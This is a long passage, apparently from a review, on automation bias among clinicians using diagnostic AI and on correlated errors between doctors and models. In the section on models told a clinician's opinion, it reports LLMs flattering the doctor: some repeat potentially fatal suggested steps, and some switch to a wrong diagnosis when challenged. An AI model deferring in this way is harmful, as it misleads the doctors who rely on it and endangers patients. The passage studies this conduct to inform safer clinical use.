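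The trial can't show whether the course helped, since everyone took it, as Bihorac points out. It also can't show how much damage the errors did, because the comparison group had correct AI advice rather than no AI. If physicians like these would have scored 80% without AI, correct advice added about 5 points and flawed advice took away about 7. If they would have scored 74%, flawed advice did almost no damage, and nearly the whole gap between the groups came from the help that correct advice gave. Damage and missed help are both bad for patients, but they call for different remedies. Switching the AI off would prevent the damage but wouldn't provide the missing help. In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi's team tested a nudge against automation bias with 72 physicians.

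### Harm measured from an unaided baseline

An older experiment did test clinicians without AI first, though its AI read chest X-rays and was not an LLM. For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused it. According to *Artificial Intelligence Models Improve Clinicians' Diagnostic Accuracy*, a news report on the study, they saw two vignettes without AI as a baseline and then six with it. Three of the six came with predictions from a reasonably accurate model, and the other three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately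 biased, for instance to rate pneumonia as highly likely in anyone aged 80 or over.

Without AI, the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study were right about 73% of the time. The ordinary model's predictions raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased model's lowered it by 11.3. The gap between good and bad advice was therefore 14.2 points, about a fifth of which came from losing the ordinary model's help rather than from being misled. Qazi's team compared only good advice with bad, so they could not separate these two effects. The same fraction may not apply to an LLM, which may help physicians much more than this model did.

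The two figures also give a rough break-even point. If a share *b* of predictions were as bad as the biased model's, the AI would do net harm once 11.3 × *b* exceeded 2.9 × (1 − *b*), which happens when *b* passes about 20%. The 2.9-point gain already accounts for the ordinary model's mistakes. Clinicians would therefore do worse on average with the AI than alone only if the model were badly flawed, although the patients affected by the flaw would do much worse. If the bias were like the one against considering anything but pneumonia in the very old, it would harm the same kind of patient every time.

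About half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap, an image showing which parts of the X-ray had most influenced the model. With the ordinary model, accuracy rose by 4.4 points for clinicians who saw heatmaps and 2.9 points for those who didn't. Heatmaps did not rescue accuracy when the model was biased, although they should have exposed the bias by highlighting features irrelevant to pneumonia, such as low bone density. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, quote Jabbour's view that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. That is difficult with a heatmap, because it shows where the model found its evidence but not why that evidence mattered.

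Image explanations have not obviously become more useful since. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% unaided to 87.7% with an AI's prediction. Adding an image explanation raised it to 88.5%, but that further gain was not statistically significant. An LLM can explain itself in sentences, which are easier to follow than a heatmap but can include invented evidence, as with the electromyogram.

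### Experience as protection

There is some evidence that experience protects clinicians from wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly.

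| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups performed almost equally well. A hospital that tested its radiologists only on cases the AI got right would wrongly conclude that junior readers with AI were as good as senior ones. But Dratsch and colleagues compared right suggestions with wrong ones and had no unaided readings, so their results are ambiguous in the same way as Qazi's. The inexperienced radiologists would presumably have rated some of those 12 mammograms wrongly without AI. When the AI suggested too high a category, the inexperienced readers' ratings shifted furthest towards it, which is better evidence of deference. AuntMinnie reports an average degree of bias of 4 for them, compared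 with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 experiment, compared readings of 20 brain scans with and without AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are weak bulges in an artery wall. In some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm where there was none. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of those scans as unremarkable without AI, but 23.3% when they saw the AI's false alarm. The figure for moderately experienced readers fell from 60.0% to 46.7%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63.3%.

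Each percentage rests on just 30 readings, so the experts may not be as fully protected as they appear. The AI's answers may also have been easier to check than those in Dratsch's mammogram experiment. When an AI marks a spot on an artery, an expert can examine that spot and dismiss it, whereas choosing between neighbouring BI-RADS categories is partly a matter of judgment. Even the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment got more than half of the ratings wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

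Why a reader changes a rating is harder to measure. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) asked radiology residents for their reasons. When they changed a BI-RADS rating, about equal numbers said that the AI had pointed out something they had missed and that they trusted it more than their first impression. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. A doctor who becomes more confident without looking again has learned nothing new about the patient. People are not always good at explaining their own decisions, but the residents' answers fit what Kourtidis and colleagues found with family physicians, some of whom seemed reassured to find their own diagnosis on a computer's list.

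### Mistakes that doctors and AI share

A clinician who gives the same wrong answer as the AI may have made the mistake independently, but some researchers count every match as deference. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation with breast images, counted a resident's answer as automation bias whenever it matched the AI's wrong suggestion.

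Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, found a way to estimate how often physicians would reach the same wrong diagnosis as an AI without its influence. Thirteen family physicians from Madrid's health service each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients, whose answers came from an LLM. In 140 of the 260 consultations, chosen at random, an AI assistant listened and showed the physician possible diagnoses during the conversation. In the other 120, it still listened and generated diagnoses, but the physician did not see them. The researchers could therefore check how often physicians' diagnoses matched wrong suggestions they had not seen.

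When the AI's wrong suggestion was hidden from physicians, their first diagnosis still matched it 19 times out of 47, or 40.4%. When they could see it, their first diagnosis matched it 29 times out of 51, or 56.9%. After adjustment for differences between physicians and cases, the gap was 17 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 36.8, so it could be due to chance. If the gap is real, about 21 of the 29 matches would have happened even if the suggestion had not been shown, and about eight were deference. Without the hidden suggestions for comparison, all 29 would have been attributed to the AI.

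The overlap was probably larger here than it would be for most pairs of doctor and AI. The cases were deliberately hard, and hard cases often resemble a more common disease, which misleads doctors and AI alike. The assistant also had only the information from the consultation, so if a physician on the wrong track never asked about the telling symptom, the assistant had no information about it either.

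Cusacovich and colleagues report how many first diagnoses were correct in each group and how many matched a correct AI suggestion. These totals allow a further check that the researchers did not make. If every such match was a correct diagnosis, the remaining correct diagnoses must come from consultations where the AI was wrong.

| Physician's first diagnosis | Suggestion hidden | Suggestion shown |
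|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: matched the AI | 19 of 47 (40%) | 29 of 51 (57%) |
| AI wrong: right diagnosis | 14 of 47 (30%) | 6 of 51 (12%) |
| AI right: matched the AI | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |

The middle row, which is the one that matters to a patient whose doctor has bad advice, suggests that physicians who saw a wrong answer missed more than half of the diagnoses they would otherwise have got right. The numbers are small, and this row depends on an assumption about the scoring. But the effect is in the same direction as in the researchers' own comparison, and the measure avoids the problem of shared error because it counts right answers instead of matching wrong ones.

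Overall, the assistant did more good than harm. Physicians could submit up to three diagnoses, and these included the right one in 75% of consultations with the assistant and 65% without, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Their first diagnosis was right in 56.4% of consultations with the assistant and 50.8% without, an inconclusive difference. The physicians had no reference works, which made it easier for the assistant to show a benefit. The paper lists Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, among its authors' affiliations.

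The benefit was also concentrated in the harder cases. In the easiest quarter, the assistant lowered accuracy by 7.7 points. This drop is weak evidence that doctors should turn the AI off when a case looks simple, because the researchers defined an easy case as one that the unaided physicians had got right. Those physicians will have got some of these cases right by luck, and any second group would tend to do worse on them, with or without AI. The same problem exaggerates the benefit in the hardest quarter, where the assistant seemed to add 43.9 points.

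### Right answers overturned

Another way to separate deference from shared error is to record each clinician's own answer first and see whether the AI changes it. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, did this with 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they repeated the estimates with help from an AI that was accurate on about half the images and substantially wrong on the rest.

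The estimate matters because a genetic test on a sample with too few tumour cells can miss a mutation and lead to the wrong treatment. One common test needs at least 25% tumour cells, so Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true figure. In 560 AI-assisted estimates, the experts moved across 25% in the AI's direction 67 times, 29 times from wrong to right and 38 times from right to wrong. The researchers report the 38 changes from right to wrong as a 7% rate of automation bias, which is within the 6% to 11% range in an earlier review of other medical fields.

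The 7% can't be compared directly with the 57% in Madrid because the two figures have different denominators. Rosbach and colleagues divided by all 560 estimates, including the many in which the expert could not have switched from a right answer to a wrong one, because the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. If, for illustration, the AI was on the wrong side of the line in a quarter of the estimates, and the experts had started on the right side in four-fifths of those, the experts could have been misled in 112 estimates and would have been misled in 34% of them.

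The count may also be too high. People who judge the same image twice seldom give the same percentage, and an expert whose first estimate was 27% could easily say 23% the next time without any AI. The experiment didn't measure how often this happens, because it had no second unaided round. The 29 improvements may be overcounted for the same reason. On average, the experts' estimates did get closer to the truth with AI. When they had unlimited time, they missed by 11.7 percentage points with AI and 13.6 without it.

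The experts had only ten seconds for half of the images in each round. The number of wrongly overturned answers was the same with and without time pressure, at 19 out of 280. Those wrong answers were off by an average of 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 points without it, but this difference could be chance because there were only 19 cases in each condition and the errors varied widely. There is stronger evidence that experts relied more on the AI when hurried. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate), their reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54.

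Moving halfway towards another opinion can be reasonable, because the average of two independent estimates is often better than either. Rosbach and colleagues cite work that treats an even split as the rational use of good advice. But the experts also moved towards the AI's bad estimates, though not as far. More experienced experts moved less, and those who had been more confident in their unaided estimates moved slightly less. Those who were more confident in their AI-assisted estimates had moved more. The researchers suggest that such confidence may increase dependence on the AI. The confidence could equally result from the move, since an expert who has just moved her estimate close to the AI's will see that the two agree.

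### Advice from people

Doctors also follow wrong advice from one another, so some of this deference may have little to do with machines. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-rays, each with a short case history and a suggested diagnosis. Human experts had prepared all the suggestions, but half of the participants believed they came from an AI and the other half believed they came from an experienced radiologist. Each participant saw six right suggestions and two wrong ones.

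Labelling the advice as AI-generated made no significant difference to diagnostic accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, but they followed it just as much. Doctors' opinions of AI advice may therefore be a poor guide to whether they will follow it, and a survey that found a hospital's radiologists sceptical would not show that they were protected against wrong advice. Physicians were also less confident in their wrong diagnoses than in their right ones, so they seem to have had some doubts about the bad advice but not acted on them.

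Gaube and colleagues found that 27.5% of the radiologists and 41.7% of the other physicians went wrong both times they were given wrong advice, while 28.3% and 17.3% went wrong neither time. They take this as a sign that some doctors are especially susceptible, but with only two such cases per person, chance alone would produce such groups. If the remaining radiologists each got one of the two cases right, radiologists as a whole went wrong on about half of the cases with wrong advice. If all radiologists were equally easy to mislead, 25% would then have gone wrong both times and 25% neither time, close to the observed figures. The same calculation gives 39% and 14% for the other physicians. Nothing the researchers measured about the participants predicted who would be misled, so a safeguard aimed at especially susceptible doctors would have little basis for identifying them.

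Gaube and colleagues included no cases without advice for comparison, so the doctors might have missed some of these diagnoses anyway. *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them* (van den Berge, Mamede and colleagues, 2012), an older Dutch experiment, comes closer to providing that comparison. In it, 38 residents read eight written cases, each headed by a suggested diagnosis like one a referring doctor or nurse might pass on, and had 75 seconds per case to agree or disagree. Half of the suggestions were wrong. According to the paper's text, the residents accepted 80% of the right suggestions and 52% of the wrong ones, but the scores it reports imply about 41% for the wrong ones.

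Before the experiment, 15 similar participants had diagnosed the same cases in the same time without any suggestions. They correctly diagnosed 82% of the cases that would later carry wrong suggestions. Anyone who could diagnose a case unaided should have been able to reject a wrong suggestion, so the difficulty of the cases may explain about 18 percentage points of the residents' acceptance rate. Even using the lower figure for that rate, the remaining 23 points or so look like deference. The comparison is imprecise, since the groups were small and agreeing with a diagnosis is a different task from producing one. But it suggests that a wrong suggestion can mislead many young doctors even when it doesn't come from a machine or include a confident explanation.

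The researchers had expected residents to trust the AI more after a run of right suggestions, but they did not. Residents who saw the four right suggestions first accepted about 37% of the wrong ones, compared with 46% among those who saw the wrong ones first. This difference was the opposite of the prediction, though well within chance. Four cases are too few for an AI to build much of a reputation, and a clinician may use the same AI for months. More recent work has varied the AI's reliability over time. In one experiment, described by Bihorac, 48 physicians listened to heart sounds while the AI got steadily worse.

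### Right answers left unused

The best-known evidence of clinicians failing to follow correct AI answers is the trial, mentioned earlier, in which GPT-4 barely helped physicians but did far better alone. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American physicians an hour for up to six vignettes. If the physicians with access to GPT-4 had submitted its answers from the researchers' own runs, they would have gained about 16 points. A safeguard that made them warier of the AI would have prevented little harm and might have removed the small benefit they got.

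Rejected advice may not explain the whole 16-point difference. All 22 surviving transcripts show that the physicians used GPT-4, but they wrote their own prompts. They may have received worse answers than GPT-4 gave in its solo runs, for which the researchers had refined the prompt and pasted in the full case each time. The score also gave credit for listing the findings for and against each diagnosis, which an LLM can do more thoroughly than a physician with ten minutes per case. It therefore measures thoroughness as well as accuracy, and a physician could lose points without rejecting a correct diagnosis.

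The Madrid consultations come closer to measuring under-reliance. When the assistant displayed a correct diagnosis, physicians put it first 82% of the time (last row of the table). In the other 18% they put something else first, although some may have listed the correct diagnosis second or third.

Later trials have found larger benefits from LLMs. Cusacovich and colleagues mention one in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' decisions about patient care, and others in which physicians seemed to gain more when they had AI training or followed a set procedure for working with it. Before the planted-error trial, Qazi's team tested LLM access with 60 LLM-trained physicians in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*. If training does help physicians use good advice, a fair part of the gap in the planted-error trial probably comes from losing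 that help.

As models improve, relying too little on AI becomes a more serious mistake than relying too much. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports on a *JAMA* essay arguing that when AI alone consistently outperforms physicians on a task, it also outperforms physicians working with AI. This is plausible when the physician's main role is to overrule a system that is usually right. It is less plausible when the physician has examined the patient and the AI has not, as is the case in most of medicine but in hardly any of these experiments.

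Evidence from real clinics is scarce. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) tested a chatbot called PreA with real patients and compared notes from doctors who had its help with notes from those who did not. A statistical classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and the researchers found no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, test ordering or treatment. They overstate this result when they call it compelling evidence that doctors did not adopt the chatbot's content directly. A doctor who copied one wrong diagnosis in fifty would leave notes much like everyone else's, as would a doctor who never read the chatbot's output.

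## Second opinions from colleagues and from other AI models

A doctor who doubts an AI's diagnosis can ask a colleague or a second AI. Doctors asked each other for second opinions long before they used AI, so there is some evidence about human second opinions to start from, though less than one might expect.

### The record among doctors

How often a second opinion changes a diagnosis shows only how often two doctors disagree. Researchers need a later test or the course of the disease to tell which doctor was right, and for many diagnoses neither settles the matter. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (2019) points out that the US National Academy of Medicine had advocated team-based diagnosis despite little evidence that it made diagnoses more accurate. The mixed results for pathology and radiology that Hartigan and colleagues describe are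 consistent with that lack of evidence. They also mention an encouraging study in which patients had fewer adverse events when emergency physicians systematically cross-checked each other's cases, but this was an association, and departments that organise cross-checks may be safer for other reasons.

Second opinions are best documented in breast screening, because a cancer that the readers miss usually becomes apparent within a few years. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. Two readers are better than one, but *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that double reading in Germany's programme found only 69.9% to 71.7% of cancers between 2011 and 2016.

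A third or fourth reader could not have found all of the remaining cancers. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) studied 119 Swiss women whose cancers appeared between screening rounds. Radiologists re-examined the screening images and saw signs of cancer in 37 of the women (31.1%), but none in the other 82. If the same share held in Germany, both readers would have missed visible signs in roughly 9% of all cancers. That may be an overestimate, since a faint shadow is easier to see when one knows that a cancer followed.

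### Why independence matters

A formula shows how much error correlation reduces the value of a second reader. Suppose the first reader is wrong in a share e₁ of cases and the second in a share e₂, and let ρ (rho) be the correlation between their errors. The chance that both are wrong is then

P(both wrong) = e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from the readers' tendency to fail on the same cases. ρ is 0 when their errors are unrelated and, for two equally accurate readers, 1 when they always fail together. The table assumes each reader is wrong in 10% of cases.

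| ρ | Both wrong, per 100 cases | Exactly one wrong, per 100 cases | Second reader right when the first is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 18.0 | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 14.4 | 72% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 9.0 | 45% |
| 0.8 | 8.2 | 3.6 | 18% |

Both readers are right 90% of the time in every row, so a hospital that knew only their accuracy could not tell whether the second reader was very useful or nearly useless.

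Some correlation between errors is almost inevitable, because some cases are hard for everybody. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a 1986 software experiment in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same program. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were unrelated. Doctors' errors also tend to coincide. In a large collection of written cases analysed in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025), individual physicians left the right diagnosis off their lists 49% of the time. If their errors were unrelated, all five members of a group would miss it in about 3% of cases, but the pooled lists of five physicians missed it in 22%. Pooling can push a right answer off the list, which explains some of the gap, but probably not most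 of it.

A second reader can be useful even when wrong. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether a mammogram shows cancer, two wrong readers necessarily agree. With an open diagnosis, they may name different diseases, and the doctor can then see that at least one of them is wrong. In the row where ρ is 0.5, if two wrong readers name the same disease 60% of the time, the second reader would contradict 6.7 of the first reader's ten errors and confirm 3.3. In 2.2 of the 6.7, the second reader is also wrong, so the doctor knows there is a problem but has the right diagnosis from neither reader.

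Those confirmed errors are the dangerous ones, and *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that isolates them. It takes the answer pairs in which at least one of two models is wrong and gives the share in which both are wrong in the same way. In the example, that share would be 3.3 out of 14.5, or 23%, compared with 3% if the models' errors were unrelated.

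Someone also has to resolve the disagreement. If two readers are equally accurate, each is equally likely to be the one who is wrong, whatever ρ is, so in half of the cases with exactly one wrong answer, the first opinion was right and the disagreement is a false alarm. Doctors tend to settle such disagreements in their own favour. *Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) combined six simulated diagnostic tasks involving over 300 medical professionals, in which an AI that was about 80% accurate gave the second opinion. When the AI contradicted them, the clinicians switched to its answer 28% of the time and otherwise kept their own. Rejecting good advice was a bigger problem than accepting bad advice.

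### Another model as the second opinion

A doctor can get a second opinion on an LLM's answer from another LLM in seconds, and may assume that models from rival companies will make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using the answers of several hundred models to thousands of general-knowledge exam questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and four options per question, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

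Models made more similar errors when they came from the same company. Accurate models also made more similar errors than weak ones did, even when they had different makers and designs. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed.

Comparing the models' agreement on wrong answers with random chance makes it look more specific to machines than it is. Exam writers often include one tempting wrong option, and two medical students who both answer incorrectly would probably both choose it. Kim and colleagues did not compare the models with people. But for a doctor using a second model to check an AI's answer, it hardly matters why that model repeats the mistake.

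Their figures also don't show how often two models fail on the same question. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports how strongly models' errors correlate, but in forecasts of future events. Across 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had pairwise correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among human forecasters. If two diagnostic models were each wrong 10% of the time and their errors had a correlation of 0.77, the second would be right on only 21% of the first one's mistakes. This comparison is loose. The study correlated errors in stated probabilities, and a surprising event increases every forecaster's error at once, so diagnostic errors may well be less correlated.

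Taking a majority vote among many models has the same problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compared 15 models on legal questions. At least one model was right 98.4% of the time, but the majority vote was right only 84.3% of the time, less than the best single model's 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and made unrelated errors, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time. In this study, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the vote often went to a wrong answer.

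Choosing models that differ should help more than choosing the best ones. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) shows mathematically that choosing the most accurate models would be best if their errors were independent. Because the errors are strongly correlated, a mixed set of weaker models can do better. In one of its examples, models from several families with an average accuracy of 72% reach the right answer, while a set averaging 81% fails because nearly all of the GPT models in it make the same error. Adding more models can reduce the error only to a certain level, because some questions are hard for all of them.

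Medical results are slightly more encouraging. Zöller and colleagues combined five LLMs, giving more weight to those with a better record. The combination included the right diagnosis in its top five more often than any single model did, but it was no better than the best model at ranking the right diagnosis first. A second model therefore seems more useful for finding a disease the doctor should consider than for confirming the one she already has in mind. *AI Consilium* (2026) argues that a good second opinion should do more than name a disease. For example, it can identify missing or contradictory information, which tests that score only the diagnosis don't measure.

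### Doctors and models together

A doctor and an LLM make less similar mistakes than two LLMs do. Zöller and colleagues compared 40,762 lists of diagnoses from physicians with lists from five LLMs, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on 2,133 cases from an online platform where physicians practise diagnosis. The LLMs left out the right diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases, and an individual physician listed it in 30% to 38% of those. Physicians listed the right diagnosis in 51% of all cases, so they did worse on the cases the LLMs missed. The researchers don't give a correlation coefficient, but these percentages imply a ρ of about 0.3. If two readers were each wrong 10% of the time and their errors had that correlation, the second would be right on 63% of the cases the first got wrong.

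When a physician and an LLM were both wrong, they were less likely than two LLMs to put the same wrong disease first. As a result, combining a physician's list of diagnoses with an LLM's worked better than using either alone, even when the LLM was worse than the average physician. Adding one of the two best LLMs to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician.

These groups were simulated. A formula merged the lists, giving the highest scores to diagnoses near the top, and no physician read an LLM's answer or had to decide whether to believe it. The results therefore show the benefit of combining independent opinions sensibly, which is an upper limit on what a hospital could expect from a doctor consulting an LLM. The LLMs are also old. Newer ones would correct more of the physicians' errors, but Zöller's figures cannot show whether the newer models' own errors would be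 more like a doctor's. Amoei and colleagues raise that possibility because LLMs learn largely from human-written text and may absorb the habits that mislead doctors.

Amoei and colleagues want each hospital to measure how often the clinician and the model are both wrong on its own cases. In their made-up example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 8%, only the model in 6%, and both in 1.5%. If the errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, so the 1.5% is 2.1 times the expected rate. They suggest rejecting a model when that ratio exceeds 1.2.

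That threshold seems much too strict. In the paper's example, the correlation between the clinician's errors and the model's (ρ) is only about 0.1, and the model is right on 84% of the cases the clinician gets wrong, compared with 92.5% if their errors were unrelated. Most hospitals would be glad to have such a second reader. The test is also too noisy for so strict a threshold. By the paper's calculation, a model whose errors were independent of the clinician's would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. A hospital would learn more by measuring how often the model is right when its doctors are wrong.

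### A model that knows the doctor's opinion

Doctors may describe a patient to an LLM, say what they think is wrong, and ask whether the model agrees. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested how this affects the model's answer. They used 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and eight models in 21 variants, which differed in how much the model reasoned before answering. They gave each model each case first alone, then with a clinician's list of diagnoses and next steps and an instruction to do its own analysis.

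When an expert clinician's list included the right diagnosis, the models included it 20.4 percentage points more often on average. Some of that gain came from copying the list. When the list lacked the right diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 points less often than they did alone. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while the rate for Gemini 3 Pro with extended reasoning did not fall.

When told a wrong opinion, most of the models still listed the right diagnosis nearly as often as before, with an average loss of 5.4 points. But the doctor will also find her own suggestions on the list, presented as the model's analysis. After seeing the expert's list, the models shared at least three diagnoses with it in 93.5% of runs, up from 65.8%. Some of Kourtidis's family physicians seemed reassured by that kind of agreement, but here it would partly come from the model repeating what the doctor had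 suggested. Amoei and colleagues report that in a randomized trial of AI as first or second opinion, GPT-4o listed all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it answered second and 3% when it answered first.

The models also repeated bad plans. Lopez's team added next steps that an inexperienced clinician might propose, and physicians rated how much harm each could do. On average, the models' own recommendations included 32.1% of the steps that could kill a patient. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of these steps, and Gemini 3 Pro, at its highest reasoning setting, repeated 11.1%.

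Several remedies worked, at least partly. One was to run each case 20 times and keep only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. This cut the repetition of potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3%, but it also removed 20.5% of the helpful steps that experts had suggested. By the test set out at the start, the benefits of such a safeguard have to make up for the good advice it discards.

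An easier remedy was to add a sentence saying that the clinician was not confident in her reasoning. GPT-5 without extended reasoning included the right diagnosis 75.5% of the time on its own and 65.1% of the time after seeing a wrong opinion, and the added sentence removed this drop. The models still gained from expert opinions, but the sentence did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous steps. Software could insert the sentence automatically, whether or not the doctor felt unsure.

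More reasoning also cut GPT-5's loss after a wrong opinion from 10.4 points to between 1.7 and 4.4, but it made no consistent difference to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The extra reasoning had a drawback, which appeared when the researchers let a clinician argue with the model, using one argument for the right diagnosis and another for a plausible wrong one.

| Model | Wrong at first, then accepted the right diagnosis | Right at first, then accepted a wrong diagnosis |
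|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 100% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5, no extended reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5, extended reasoning | 26.3–27.5% | 5.6–7.3% |
| Qwen3-80B, thinking version | 11.9% | 6.6% |

GPT-4o changes its answer for almost anyone who disagrees, so a doctor learns nothing from winning an argument with it. GPT-5 with extended reasoning keeps its answer when challenged, even if that answer is wrong. Lopez and colleagues suggest asking models that yield easily for a diagnosis before telling them one's own, and treating the answers of models that don't yield as separate opinions that aren't worth debating. That seems right, and asking for the diagnosis first would do no harm with any model. The study's cases had all appeared in a famous journal, so some models may have been trained on them, which would make those models look harder to mislead than they would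 be with a new patient.

### A colleague who has used the same AI

A human colleague may have consulted the same AI, and if both doctors repeat its error, the second opinion is worth very little. *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) offers a more hopeful finding, that AI predictions can help people learn without making their errors more alike. In the first of two field experiments, medical novices learned to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans and then practised on real cases. Some had an AI's predictions during training, some during practice, some during both and some not at all.

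The researchers then simulated committees by drawing two participants at random and, if they disagreed, a third to break the tie. They compared each committee's accuracy with what three people of the same ability would achieve if their errors were unrelated.

| AI available | Individual accuracy | Committee's shortfall from independence |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 68% | 6 points |
| In training only | 71% | 7 points |
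| In practice only | 75% | 2 points |
| In training and practice | 81% | 2 points |

A majority vote among three people who are each right 68% of the time, with unrelated errors, would be right about 76% of the time. A six-point shortfall removes most of that eight-point improvement, so the novices without AI had little to gain from consulting each other. Novices who had AI during practice were more accurate and made more varied mistakes.

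This is surprising, because everybody in the last two groups saw the same predictions. It probably happened because the novices rejected the AI's wrong predictions about two-thirds of the time, so the AI corrected many errors they would otherwise have shared while spreading its own to only a minority. If each novice decides separately, a colleague with the same AI would catch about two-thirds of the errors it caused. If clinicians accepted 60% of an AI's wrong answers, the colleague would catch only 40%. Clinicians may accept wrong answers more often from an LLM that produces fluent arguments for its diagnosis than from the image-reading AI here, which gave only probabilities and a few features of the scan.

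When novices had AI only during practice, the share of actual cancers they caught fell by 9 percentage points, and their accuracy rose because they raised fewer false alarms. Making mistakes more varied isn't worth it if more of them are missed cancers. The committees also never met, so the results leave out discussion, in which a confident colleague can talk others into an error.

In the second experiment, one group had the AI for the first 15 of 30 cases and then worked without it. On the last 15, its committees fell 3 points short of independence, compared with 6 for participants who had never had AI, so some of the benefit lasted after the AI was removed. A group that had trained with the AI but practised without it did no better than those who had never had it. Learning from the same AI seems to have raised everyone's accuracy without making their remaining errors less alike.

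### Reading too much into agreement

A doctor can also misjudge how much reassurance to take from an AI that agrees with her. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (working paper, 2023, revised 2025), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues gave 227 professional radiologists chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The history improved their readings, but the AI's predictions made no difference on average. The predictions improved readings when the AI was very sure and made them worse when it wasn't.

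The researchers trace this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. To see why the second mistake matters, suppose a patient has a 20% chance of pneumonia before the X-ray, which is odds of 1 to 4. The radiologist sees a shadow that is four times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without, so the odds rise to 1 to 1, or 50%. The AI then flags pneumonia. If its evidence were independent and just as strong, the odds would rise to 4 to 1, or 80%. But if the AI is responding to the same shadow, the chance is still 50%.

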